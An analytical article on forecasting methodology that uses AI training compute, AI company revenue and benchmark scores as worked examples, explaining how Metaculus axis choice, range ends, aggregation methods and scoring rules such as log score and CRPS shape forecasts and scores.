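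Even for a positive, growing quantity, a linear axis is adequate if the plausible range is narrow. A reasonable limit is a range whose highest value is about ten times its lowest, because of how Metaculus stores a forecast. It stores 201 values of the cumulative distribution, which divide the range into 200 equal cells, and it doesn't keep the shape of the forecast within a cell. The table gives the width of the lowest cell as a share of the lowest value in the range.

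| Top of range ÷ bottom of range | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000% | 7.2% |

When the top of the range is ten times the bottom, a linear axis can still distinguish values 5% apart at the bottom, which is finer than most people's beliefs. When the top is a hundred times the bottom, the lowest cell runs from the bottom value to one and a half times that value. The superforecasters' range for 2024 spending, $10 million to $70 million, would have fitted on a linear axis. But a Metaculus question about the largest training run before explosive growth begins has an estimate of 5.5×10³⁰ operations, with a range from 4.1×10²⁸ to 1.1×10³⁹. A linear axis covering that range could distinguish values only near the top.

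### The grid problem

If a question writer uses a linear axis that extends to 10³⁰ operations, each of the 200 cells is 5×10²⁷ wide. The first cell contains every value from 10²⁴ up to 5×10²⁷, including all three resolved outcomes on Metaculus, as well as Grok 4's training compute and RAND's threshold of 10²⁷.

| Operations | Cells on a linear axis to 10³⁰ | Cells on a logarithmic axis from 10²⁴ to 10³⁰ |
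|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 0.002 | 33 |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 0.02 | 33 |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 0.2 | 33 |
| 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | 1.8 | 33 |
| 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ | 18 | 33 |
| 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ | 180 | 33 |

On the linear axis, forecasters who expect 10²⁵ and 4×10²⁷ operations cannot enter different forecasts, though their expectations differ 400-fold. The top order of magnitude takes up nine-tenths of the grid. A uniform forecast over this axis, which the baseline score uses to represent no knowledge, therefore gives a 90% probability that the largest run will exceed 10²⁹ operations.

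Metaculus also limits the probability in any one cell to 20%, which makes this worse. A forecaster who is sure that the answer lies below 5×10²⁷ can't put all the probability in the first cell. The closest permitted forecast puts about 20% in each of the first five cells, and its median is 1.25×10²⁸, or 25 times the size of the Grok 4 run. A reader would wrongly conclude that the forecaster expects enormous growth.

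With a logarithmic axis, the cells are 7% wide everywhere and the 20% limit hardly ever matters. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to make a range wide enough to hold the answer and no wider, but extra room on a logarithmic axis loses little precision. Extending the axis to 10³² would only widen its cells from 7% to 10%, while extending the linear axis that far would move the end of its first cell to 5×10²⁹.

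### Quantities that can be zero

Some quantities grow multiplicatively but can be zero. For example, Epoch AI tracks and projects the number of AI models trained with more than a given amount of compute. For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, that number was zero until Grok-3.

Metaculus deals with this through a setting called the zero point. If a question writer leaves it blank, the axis is linear. Otherwise the axis measures the logarithm of the distance from the zero point. For a range from a to b with zero point z, Metaculus's formula simplifies to

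position = ln((x − z) / (a − z)) / ln((b − z) / (a − z))

Setting z to 0 gives the plain logarithmic axis, which can't start at 0 because the formula would then divide by zero. With z below 0, the axis can start at 0. For example, if a question about the number of models above some threshold has a range from 0 to 999 and a zero point of −1, a count of 0 sits at the left end, 9 a third of the way along, 99 two-thirds of the way and 999 at the right end. The step from 0 to 1 gets 10% of the axis, which seems right for a question where "none" and "one" are very different answers.

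The choice of zero point matters, however, because values much smaller than its distance from zero are spaced almost linearly, and only larger values are spaced logarithmically. With a zero point of −100 on the same range, the counts from 0 to 9 would take up less than 4% of the axis.

Differences are harder to put on a logarithmic scale because they can be negative. One question listed by Metaculus (2024) asks how much larger, in operations, the largest model from non-authoritarian countries will be than the largest from authoritarian countries on January 1, 2030. The forecast is 2.6×10²⁵, with a range from 5.4×10²⁴ to 2.7×10²⁶. A fiftyfold range needs a logarithmic axis, but the answer will be negative if the largest authoritarian model is bigger. A zero point far enough below zero would allow negative values, but it would also put the finest cells at the most negative end, where hardly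 anyone expects the answer to be. Asking for the ratio of the two models' compute would be simpler. A ratio is always positive, and on a logarithmic axis a twofold lead for either side is the same distance from parity.

### Combining single numbers

Suppose three people each give one number for the largest training run by some date: 10²⁶, 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ operations. There are three common ways to combine them. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by three. The median takes the middle one. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, which is the same as averaging the exponents. Since (26 + 27 + 29) / 3 = 27.33, the geometric mean is about 10^27.33 operations. The first row of the table gives the results, and the other rows change one forecast at a time.

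| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶, 10²⁷, 10²⁹ | 3.4×10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2.2×10²⁷ |
| 10²⁶, 10²⁷, 10³⁰ | 3.3×10²⁹ | 10²⁷ | 4.6×10²⁷ |
| 10²⁴, 10²⁷, 10²⁹ | 3.4×10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | 4.6×10²⁶ |

The arithmetic mean is roughly the highest forecast divided by three. Raising that forecast tenfold raises the mean almost tenfold, while cutting the lowest forecast a hundredfold barely changes it. The geometric mean gives equal weight to each forecast's ratio to the others, so one absurdly low forecast distorts it as much as one absurdly high one, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero. The median is not affected by how extreme either kind of outlier is, but it also loses any information they carry.

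If the three numbers were equally likely outcomes instead of three people's guesses, their arithmetic mean, 3.4×10²⁸, would be the expected amount of compute, which would be useful for budgeting electricity. But the mean is a poor summary of where the group thinks the answer will fall, because two of the three people expect less than a thirtieth of that amount.

The XPT's published figures are medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published after 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, reports that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. The median forecasts still did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Combining forecasts cannot remove an error that most of the group shares, and most superforecasters underestimated training costs.

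### Combining whole distributions

When each person gives a distribution, the axis can also affect the combined forecast. For example, two forecasters might give bell curves on a logarithmic axis, centred on 10²⁶ and 10²⁸, each with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. Each forecaster then gives about a 68% chance that the outcome will be within a factor of three of their curve's centre.

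With F₁ and F₂ for their cumulative distributions, the linear pool is

F(x) = (F₁(x) + F₂(x)) / 2

The lower forecaster gives a 97.7% probability to an outcome below 10²⁷ operations, the higher forecaster gives 2.3%, and the pooled probability is their average, 50%. An outcome below 10²⁷ is the same event as an exponent below 27, so all three probabilities are the same on a linear or logarithmic axis.

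Quantile averaging works on their quantiles, Q₁(p) and Q₂(p), instead:

Q(p) = (Q₁(p) + Q₂(p)) / 2

The midpoint between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ is 10²⁷ on a logarithmic axis and 5.05×10²⁷ on a linear one. The choice of axis therefore changes every quantile of the combined forecast by the same factor of about five.

| Quantile | Linear pool, either axis | Quantile averaging, logarithmic axis | Quantile averaging, linear axis |
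|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3×10²⁵ | 1.5×10²⁶ | 7.6×10²⁶ |
| 25% | 1.0×10²⁶ | 4.6×10²⁶ | 2.3×10²⁷ |
| 50% | 1.0×10²⁷ | 1.0×10²⁷ | 5.1×10²⁷ |
| 75% | 1.0×10²⁸ | 2.2×10²⁷ | 1.1×10²⁸ |
| 95% | 4.4×10²⁸ | 6.6×10²⁷ | 3.4×10²⁸ |

The linear pool has two peaks, one around each forecaster's centre, and puts 16% of its probability on the order of magnitude around 10²⁷. Quantile averaging on the logarithmic axis puts 68% on that range, four times as much as either forecaster did. An organiser who averages quantiles should therefore state which axis they used, and for compute it should be logarithmic.

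In practice, the linear pool doesn't depend on the axis only if the grid is fine enough to represent the forecasts. On the linear axis up to 10³⁰, nearly all of the lower forecaster's distribution falls in the first cell, and Metaculus's 20% limit would distort it before any averaging.

Taking the median of the distributions avoids the choice between the two methods. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, cite a proof that the median forecast is the same whether it is taken over probabilities or over quantiles. With an odd number of forecasters, it is also the same on a linear or logarithmic axis, because changing the axis doesn't change the order of the values. With an even number, the median is the average of the middle two values, which does depend on the axis.

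### Which method is more accurate

The evidence is mixed. Taylor and Meng report in their review that quantile averaging did better than the linear pool on surveys of professional economic forecasters. Some studies of electricity prices favored quantile averaging and others favored the linear pool, while a study of wave heights found no real difference. Several studies of distributions from expert judgment in various fields found the linear pool noticeably more accurate, because averaging quantiles made the combined forecast too narrow.

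That last group is the closest, though imperfect, match to forecasting AI compute. The explanation is probably how confident the individuals are. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that if every forecaster is well calibrated, the linear pool is underconfident, and more so the more they disagree. Quantile averaging can be less underconfident, but Krüger shows that it doesn't preserve full calibration either. If the individuals are overconfident, the pool's extra width corrects for that. The XPT's cost question looks like such a case. If $178 million is anywhere near the right figure for 2024, even the superforecasters' typical 95% quantile of $70 million was much too low.

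The CRPS gives the linear pool a guarantee. At any threshold, write a and b for the gaps between the two forecasters' cumulative probabilities and the actual outcome (0 or 1). The pool's gap is their average, and

((a + b) / 2)² = (a² + b²) / 2 − (a − b)² / 4

The left side is the pool's penalty at that threshold, and the first term on the right is the forecasters' average penalty. The last term depends only on how much they disagree, because the outcome cancels out of a − b. Summed over all thresholds on the logarithmic axis, it comes to 0.36 for the two forecasters here, so the pool's CRPS is 0.36 orders of magnitude better than their average whatever the outcome. Krüger extends this result to any number of forecasters and to a family of scoring rules. The result doesn't establish which of the two averaging methods is better, because Taylor and Meng show that under one popular scoring rule,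 averaging at any angle between them also scores no worse than the individuals' average.

How the two methods compare depends on where the outcome falls:

| Outcome | CRPS of linear pool | CRPS of quantile averaging on the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ or 10²⁸ | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.37 | 0.12 |

The linear pool scores better if one forecaster turns out to be right, but quantile averaging scores much better if the truth lies between them. An organiser who thinks the forecasters share a view of the world and differ only through small errors of judgment therefore has reason to average quantiles. But forecasters often disagree about compute because one thinks spending will hit a ceiling and another thinks it won't. The linear pool is then the safer choice, because the halfway point describes a future that neither expects.

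Taylor and Meng propose a compromise that averages along a slanted line between the curves, at the angle that scores best on past data. Metaculus's compute question has had only three outcomes so far, which is little data for choosing the angle.

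## Scoring a number that was off by a factor of two: AI company revenue in 2025

The axis of a numeric question also affects how many points a forecast earns. The AI Digest survey asked for the combined "publicly reported annualized revenues" (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by December 31, 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and Epoch AI gives the outcome as $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low by $14.4 billion, or by a factor of 1.9, and scoring rules differ in which of these errors they measure.

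### Where the forecast went wrong

Binksmith and colleagues gave respondents a recent figure for each company: $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic by the end of that year, and $100 million for xAI in November. These add up to $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI figure was already out of date when the survey opened. Epoch AI later put OpenAI at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion at the end of 2024, or $6.4 billion together.

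The median forecast was 3.4 times the supplied $4.7 billion. Actual revenue grew to 4.75 times the corrected $6.4 billion. The error is therefore the product of two smaller ones:

30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

If respondents made their forecasts by multiplying the figure they saw, the outdated figure and the underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the error. Epoch AI puts more weight on the underestimate of growth. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

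Some respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year, which is much lower when a company is growing fast. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey despite forecasting only about $17 billion, made that mistake. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra concludes that it made no difference, because the forecast came from multiplying the survey's own starting figure, which was annualized. The forecast nevertheless matched total revenue for 2025, which was roughly $17 billion. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, Epoch AI found nine who clearly meant annualized revenue and two who clearly meant the full year.

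### What respondents entered

The survey asked each respondent for a single number and let them add an 80% interval. According to the AI Futures Project, that number was the respondent's median, and the published forecast is the median of those medians. On revenue, 317 people answered and 111 gave a valid interval. Only 57.7% of those intervals contained the outcome, $30.4 billion, the lowest share for any of the survey's seven numeric questions. All 111 intervals were scored against the same outcome, so the low share is evidence that one result surprised many people, not that they were poorly calibrated in general.

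These answers alone aren't enough to compute a log score, which needs a probability density at the outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that an organiser would first have to interpolate a curve between the reported points. Their alternative is to score the intervals directly, with a penalty for width and a steeper one for missing the outcome. For an 80% interval, the penalty for a miss is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval. Lower scores are better, and a respondent who gave $10 billion to $25 billion would get 15 for the width plus 10 × 5.4 for the miss, or 69 in total.

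### One forecast on two axes

To see how the axis affects a log score, suppose a forecaster enters a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic axis) with a median of $16 billion. Its standard deviation is 0.5 in natural-log units, which is a factor of about 1.65. The 80% interval runs from $8.4 billion to $30.4 billion, so the outcome falls almost exactly on its upper end.

That is a realistic amount of uncertainty. On Metaculus' 2025 copy of the revenue question, the combined forecast from nine forecasters that February had nearly the same spread, with a median of $18.2 billion and quartiles of $13.8 billion and $26.2 billion. An earlier copy, Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), drew a much wider forecast from its first seven forecasters, with a median of $15.7 billion and quartiles of $8.7 billion and $29.8 billion. That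 question stayed open through 2025, and a later estimate from 13 forecasters was $29.8 billion.

Suppose the question ranges from $1 billion to $100 billion, closed at both ends. The outcome is ln(30.4 / 16) = 0.642 natural-log units above the median, or 1.28 standard deviations. The rest of the calculation depends on the axis.

| | Logarithmic axis | Linear axis |
|---|---|---|
| Density at the outcome | 0.350 per natural-log unit | 0.0115 per $1 billion |
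| Length of the range | ln(100 / 1) = 4.605 | 100 − 1 = 99 |
| Density relative to an even spread | 0.350 × 4.605 = 1.61 | 0.0115 × 99 = 1.14 |
| Log score | 0.477 | 0.131 |
| Baseline score | +24 | +7 |

When both ends of the range are closed, the constant b in Metaculus's formula is 1, so the baseline score is 100 × ln(density) / 2. For the same belief and the same outcome, the score is more than three times as high on the logarithmic axis.

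The scores differ because the baseline score compares the forecast with probability spread evenly along the axis, which gives a different distribution on each axis. The median of that distribution is $50.5 billion on the linear axis and $10 billion on the logarithmic one. At $30.4 billion, its density is 1.01% per billion on the linear axis and 0.71% per billion on the logarithmic one, so the baseline is harder to beat on the linear axis.

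The two even spreads have the same density at $21.5 billion. Below that, the logarithmic one is denser and therefore harder to beat.

| Outcome | Baseline, logarithmic axis | Baseline, linear axis |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | +43 | +81 |
| $16 billion | +65 | +80 |
| $21.5 billion | +56 | +56 |
| $30.4 billion | +24 | +7 |
| $60 billion | −110 | −161 |

Before the outcome was known, this forecaster would have expected an average score of about +40 on the logarithmic axis and +55 on the linear one. The forecaster still has no reason to misreport, since the log score is proper on either axis. But the difference makes baseline scores hard to interpret, because a forecaster with +55 on a linear question hasn't necessarily done better than one with +40 on a logarithmic question.

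### Why peer scores hardly move

Peer scores depend on the differences between forecasters' log scores, and those are the same on any axis. Write g(x) for the position of the value x on the axis, running from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right, and g′(x) for its slope, which is the length of axis that each extra billion dollars takes up near x. If a forecaster's density per billion is f(x), the density per unit of axis is f(x) / g′(x), so that the probability in any small interval stays the same. The log score is therefore

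log score = ln f(x) − ln g′(x)

On the linear axis, g′(x) is 1/99 everywhere. On the logarithmic axis it is 1/(4.605x), which shrinks as x grows. Either way, the second term depends only on the axis and the outcome. For two forecasters with densities f₁ and f₂, it cancels:

(ln f₁(x) − ln g′(x)) − (ln f₂(x) − ln g′(x)) = ln f₁(x) − ln f₂(x)

To check this with numbers, add a bolder forecaster whose bell curve has a median of $45 billion and a standard deviation of 0.25.

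| Forecaster | Baseline, logarithmic axis | Baseline, linear axis |
|---|---|---|
| Median $16 billion | +24 | +7 |
| Median $45 billion | +38 | +21 |
| Difference | 14 | 14 |

If these two were the only people on the question, their peer scores would be −14 and +14 on both axes. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025), a guide to a software package for scoring forecasts, gives the general result that rankings by log score do not change under any change of scale that keeps the values in order.

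### Where the floor and the cap interfere

The cancellation is exact only if nobody adjusts the densities. Metaculus adjusts them by adding a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast to enforce its floor. This density is uniform along the question's own axis, so its size in dollars depends on whether that axis is linear or logarithmic. At $30.4 billion, it is about 0.010% per billion on the linear axis and 0.007% on the logarithmic one.

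The floor matters for forecasters who gave almost no probability to what happened. Suppose a third forecaster has the same $16 billion median as the first but a standard deviation of only 0.1. The outcome is more than six standard deviations away, where the original density is practically zero, so the floor determines the score. The baseline score is −230 on both axes.

If only the first and third forecasters competed, the first would have a peer score of about +254 on the logarithmic axis and +237 on the linear one. This 17-point gap equals the difference between the first forecaster's baseline scores on the two axes, because the third forecaster's baseline score no longer changes with the axis. Without any floor, the first forecaster's peer score would be about +908 on both axes.

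The cap of about 35 has the opposite effect. A forecaster who was certain of $30.4 billion, and right, would score about +178 on either axis, beating the first forecaster by 154 points on the logarithmic axis and 171 on the linear one. Most forecasts of next year's revenue are far less precise. On the logarithmic axis, the cap affects a bell curve only if the curve's standard deviation is below about 5%.

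Metaculus stores each forecast in 200 cells, which causes a smaller discrepancy. Near $30 billion, a cell is about $0.5 billion wide on the linear axis and $0.7 billion wide on the logarithmic axis, which is too narrow to matter for these forecasts.

### CRPS has no such protection

The CRPS adds up squared gaps along the axis, so stretching part of the axis gives the gaps there more weight. That extra weight doesn't cancel when one forecaster's score is subtracted from another's, so stretching the axis can change which forecaster wins.

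| Forecaster | CRPS in dollars | CRPS in natural-log units |
|---|---|---|
| Median $16 billion | $9.1 billion | 0.41 |
| Median $45 billion | $9.9 billion | 0.26 |

Lower scores are better, so the cautious forecaster wins when errors are measured in dollars, but the bold one wins clearly when they are measured in logs. Their medians missed by almost the same dollar amount, $14.4 billion and $14.6 billion, but $16 billion was too low by a factor of 1.9, while $45 billion was too high by a factor of only 1.5.

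Dollar scores penalize a forecast less for being too low than for being too high by the same factor. If the median respondent had been too high by a factor of 1.9, the forecast would have been $57.8 billion and the error $27.4 billion, nearly twice as large. If forecasters think in growth rates and are equally likely to err in either direction, most of the points they lose will come from overshooting.

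Averaging over several questions creates another problem, because the largest quantities dominate the result. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by August 2026. Suppose a forecaster had been too low by the same factor of 1.9 at three dates:

| Date | Revenue | Error in dollars | Error in natural-log units |
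|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6.4 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.64 |
| End of 2025 | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | 0.64 |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | $49.7 billion | 0.64 |

The forecast for the last date accounts for about three-quarters of the total dollar error, although it was no worse than the others. The average dollar error therefore mostly reflects that one forecast.

The sums are also less precise than they look. According to Epoch AI, when customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the share the platform passes on, while Anthropic counts the full price.

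The imbalance is likely to grow. Cotra's median for the three companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 is $110 billion, with a 20% quantile of $60 billion and an 80% quantile of $300 billion. If revenue reached $300 billion, the median would be too low by $190 billion, 13 times the survey's miss for 2025, but by a factor of only 2.7. Revenue has probably passed Cotra's median already. You and Bye put OpenAI above $40 billion in August, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes its Anthropic figure from the company's filing.

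### Revenue against public concern

The survey's last question was what percentage of Americans would name advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup polls. The share was below 0.5% at the time. The median forecast was 2%, and Epoch AI gives the outcome as 0.625%.

| | Revenue | Public concern |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | $16 billion | 2% |
| Outcome | $30.4 billion | 0.625% |
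| Absolute error | 14.4 | 1.375 |
| Error as a factor | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Absolute error in natural-log units | 0.64 | 1.16 |

If the errors are averaged as raw numbers, revenue makes up 91% of the combined error. That share is meaningless because it depends on the unit. If the survey had asked for revenue in millions, the revenue error would be 14,400 and would make up nearly all of the combined error. If it had asked in trillions, revenue would make up 1%. Log errors don't depend on the unit, and by that measure public concern was by far the worse forecast.

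The ratio is sensitive to small differences when the numbers are this low, though. Epoch AI notes that the outcome depends on which months one averages, and Cotra gives the December 2025 figure as 1%. If the outcome were 1%, the forecast would be too high by a factor of 2.0 instead of 3.2 and would look about as good as the revenue forecast. That difference of 0.375 percentage points, too small to matter for most purposes, removes 40% of the log error. If the relevant poll had found nobody who named technology, the log error would be infinite.

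The revenue forecast also seems at least as serious a mistake as the public-concern forecast. Respondents expected an issue that hardly anyone mentioned to become one that few people mentioned, which was wrong only in degree. An investor or a government planning for electricity demand would have lost much more by relying on the revenue forecast.

### Scoring after a log transform

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty, because infections grow exponentially and one country may have thousands of times as many cases as another. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking the logarithm of both forecast and outcome before computing the CRPS. They tested this on weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, covering seven models and 32 locations from March 2021 to December 2022.

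Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles and was scored twice with the weighted interval score, a close approximation to the CRPS, once using the raw counts and once after replacing every count x with ln(x + 1).

On raw counts, the scores mostly followed the size of the epidemic. Models scored worst when they predicted further growth just after a peak. Missing the start of a new wave had little effect on their scores because the numbers were still low. The log transform penalized missed upswings much more heavily. The ranking of models for any single forecast usually stayed similar, but average rankings changed noticeably, although the Hub's combined forecast came first either way. One model that tended to overshoot did better under the log transform, while the Hub's simple baseline model did worse, partly because it often put probability on zero cases.

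Bosse and colleagues argue for the transform partly because a log error is roughly a percentage error when the forecast and outcome are close. They also argue that it measures how well a forecaster predicted exponential growth, because it equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. For example, growing from the corrected $6.4 billion to $16 billion in one year implies a continuous growth rate of 0.92, and growing to $30.4 billion implies 1.56. The difference is 0.64, the same log error as before.

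The third argument for the log scale is that it can keep any one group of questions from dominating an average score. If uncertainty grows in proportion to the quantity, a good forecaster can expect about the same log-scale CRPS on small and large quantities. In the Hub's data, raw scores grew slightly less than proportionally, roughly as the median forecast raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89. The log transform therefore overcorrected a little and gave small counts somewhat higher scores than large ones.

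All three arguments apply to AI revenue, which has grown by a multiple each year. They are weaker for public concern, where there is no strong reason to expect exponential growth.

### Reasons not to transform everything

Bosse and colleagues recommend log-scale scores as a complement to raw ones, and they don't want organisers to use them everywhere. Zeros are the most obvious obstacle. The usual solution works like Metaculus's zero point: add a constant a to every value before taking the logarithm. The choice of a also determines how much the small quantities count. The survey's two questions illustrate how strong the effect can be:

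| Constant added | Log error, revenue | Log error, public concern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

With no constant added, the forecast of public concern was worse than the forecast of revenue. Adding 1 makes the two errors equal, and adding 10 makes the revenue forecast far worse. Bosse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the constant makes little difference to values more than five times its size. When a is 1, revenue is large enough for this rule to apply, but a share of 0.625% is not. Adding a constant also makes the score depend on the unit again, since 1 means a billion dollars in one question and a percentage point in the other.

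Small values cause trouble on a log scale even when they aren't zero. A forecast that covers both 1 case and 20 cases may be sensible, but on a log scale it is extremely wide and scores worse as a result. Places with hardly any infections can then affect the overall score more than places with full hospitals. Some users want the opposite, and Bracher, Ray and colleagues had argued that raw scores rightly give more weight to the places where most people are ill. A health minister allocating beds cares about the number of patients, whereas one watching for a new wave may care more about a doubling from a low level. Bosse and colleagues suggest that organisers ask users about these priorities, and mention a weighted sum of raw and transformed scores as one way to serve both.

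An organiser who transforms the forecasts and the outcome has to do so before scoring, because taking the logarithm of a finished CRPS makes the rule improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, forecasters got the best expected score by reporting a standard deviation of 0.9 when the true one was 1.

The ordinary percentage error, which divides the error by the outcome, also rewards dishonest forecasts. It is 47% for revenue and 220% for public concern. A forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, while one that is too high has no limit, so forecasters do best by reporting lower numbers than they believe. Using the formula in Bosse's guide, the invented forecaster with a median of $16 billion would minimise the expected percentage error by answering about $12.5 billion. Under the absolute log error, the best answer is still $16 billion, because taking logs doesn't change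 which outcome is the median.

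## Setting the ends of a numeric range: benchmark scores

The revenue examples assumed a range from $1 billion to $100 billion. On Metaculus, the question writer picks the ends of the range and decides whether each is closed or open. Forecasters can place probability beyond an open end but not beyond a closed one. In Metaculus's example of a candidate's vote share, a range from 0% to 100% should have closed ends because no result can fall outside it. If the range is 30% to 70%, both ends should be open, since results such as 25% or 75% are possible even if unlikely.

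Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models, report the percentage of problems a model solves, so 0 and 100 are natural ends for the range. The ends are harder to set for benchmarks that have no obvious maximum, and for those where the differences that matter fall within the last few points before 100%.

Metaculus tells question writers to choose a range that covers most possible outcomes, not only the most likely ones, but is no wider than necessary. If the range is too wide, all the forecasts fall within a small part of it. If it is too narrow, the outcome may fall outside it, which is a real risk with AI because one new model can multiply the record score. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%.

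### Outcomes outside the range

Outcomes regularly fall beyond an open end of a range. One Metaculus question about US inflation in 2021 had an upper end of 6.5% and resolved as "> 6.5". In such cases, Metaculus scores only the total probability that each forecaster placed beyond that end.

Suppose the revenue question had a range of $1 billion to $30 billion with an open upper end. The outcome, $30.4 billion, would have been just above that range. Three forecasters might have scored as follows.

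| Forecaster's belief | Probability above $30 billion | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% between $30 billion and $35 billion, the rest lower | 60% | −0.51 |
| 60% around $300 billion, the rest lower | 60% | −0.51 |
| 90% between $28 billion and $30 billion, 10% higher | 10% | −2.30 |

The second forecaster expected ten times the actual revenue but scores the same as the first, whose estimate was close. The third was off by a billion or two and scores far worse than either. Readers can't tell the first two forecasts apart either, because they see only "60% above $30 billion".

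An outcome beyond a closed end is a much bigger problem, because the question writer ruled it out and nobody could put any probability on it. None of the organiser's options is satisfactory. Widening the range while the question is open changes the question people have already answered, and anyone who doesn't come back to update has no probability in the new part. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to open questions for reasons like this. Resolving the question at the bound keeps the scores but records a false outcome, and it rewards people who piled probability against that end. Resolving it as "above the range" gives everyone the same terrible score.

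The remaining option is to annul the question, which Metaculus does when events overturn one of its key assumptions. Nobody is then scored, which is fair to the forecasters. But annulling every such question removes the biggest surprises from the track record, which makes the forecasters look better than they were.

### A wider range raises everyone's baseline score

If the writer doubles the range, the even spread that the baseline score uses for comparison becomes half as dense, while a forecaster's density per unit stays the same. With closed ends, the forecaster's baseline score therefore rises by

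100 × ln(2) / 2 ≈ 35 points

without any change in belief. That is a lot, because the median baseline score on Metaculus's numeric and date questions was only +14 as of November 2023, according to Metaculus.

For example, two forecasters might predict a benchmark score that turns out to be 1.13. The careful one enters a bell curve centred on 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, while the vague one spreads probability evenly from 0.6 to 1.8.

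| Range, closed at both ends | Careful forecaster | Vague forecaster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | +58 | +26 | 32 |
| 0 to 4 | +92 | +60 | 32 |
| 0 to 8 | +127 | +95 | 32 |

The vague forecaster on the widest range scores higher than the careful one on the narrowest, so baseline scores are a poor measure of skill when questions have different ranges. Peer scores don't have this problem, since the difference between the two forecasters is 32 points in every row. The worst possible baseline score is −230 for any range, so a wider range increases the reward for a good forecast but not the maximum penalty for a bad one.

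Opening an end has much less effect, because one open end only lowers the constant in the formula from 1 to 0.95, which adds less than 3 points. When a writer isn't sure how high the outcome could go, a moderate range with an open end is usually better than a very wide closed one. The range should still be wide enough that most forecasters put only a few percent beyond the open end, because the score doesn't depend on how they distribute that probability.

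### RE-Bench and its estimated ceiling

RE-Bench, made by the evaluation group METR, has no obvious maximum score. It consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. On each problem, the starting code scores 0 and a solution by human experts scores 1, so a model that beats the experts scores more than 1. The benchmark score is the average over the problems.

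The record was about 0.6 when the AI Digest survey asked for the best score by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. Epoch AI reports that 86.6% of the 149 valid 80% intervals contained the outcome. The median was so close partly by luck, though. The 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested.

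Respondents could work out a ceiling of 1.82 from the survey's background notes by averaging the estimated maximum scores on the seven problems, which ranged from 1.25 to 2.53. Some still forecast a higher score. They may have thought the estimates were too low, but after reading their explanations, Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered the ceiling.

A closed upper end at 1.82 would have prevented these impossible forecasts. A respondent who tried to enter 2.5 might then have read the notes and made a better forecast, but could just as easily have entered 1.82 and moved on. That answer would have looked like a confident prediction of perfect performance, even though the respondent had misunderstood the scale. The impossible forecasts at least showed the organisers that some people were confused. They also didn't affect the median, which would still have been 1.1 if every answer above 1.82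 had been lowered to 1.82.

A closed end would also have been risky because the average maximum depends on which problems are counted. For five of the seven, it ranges from 1.54 to 2.03. If the five tested problems had been the ones with the highest maximums, a legitimate result could have exceeded 1.82.

The range would have worked better with an open end at about 2 and the estimated ceiling printed beside the answer box. The survey could also have asked anyone who answered above the ceiling to confirm the number and explain it. That would have separated people who disputed the estimate from people who never saw it. Closed ends are best kept for limits that follow from the definition of the score, such as 100% of problems solved.

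### FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro

LEAP's benchmark questions used percentages, so the answers had to fall between 0% and 100%. Its first survey asked for the highest accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. The record was 19% in April 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert predicted 75% by the end of 2030, a quarter of experts predicted 60% or less, and the median member of the public predicted 50%.

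By the end of 2025, the record had risen from 19% to 40.7% in under nine months. That is nearly two-fifths of the way to 75%, with five years left before the deadline. LEAP's question covers only Tiers 1 to 3, so scores on Tier 4, a later and harder set of problems meant to take experts weeks or months, can't resolve it. But a model that solved nearly all of Tier 4 would very probably solve more than 75% of the easier problems too.

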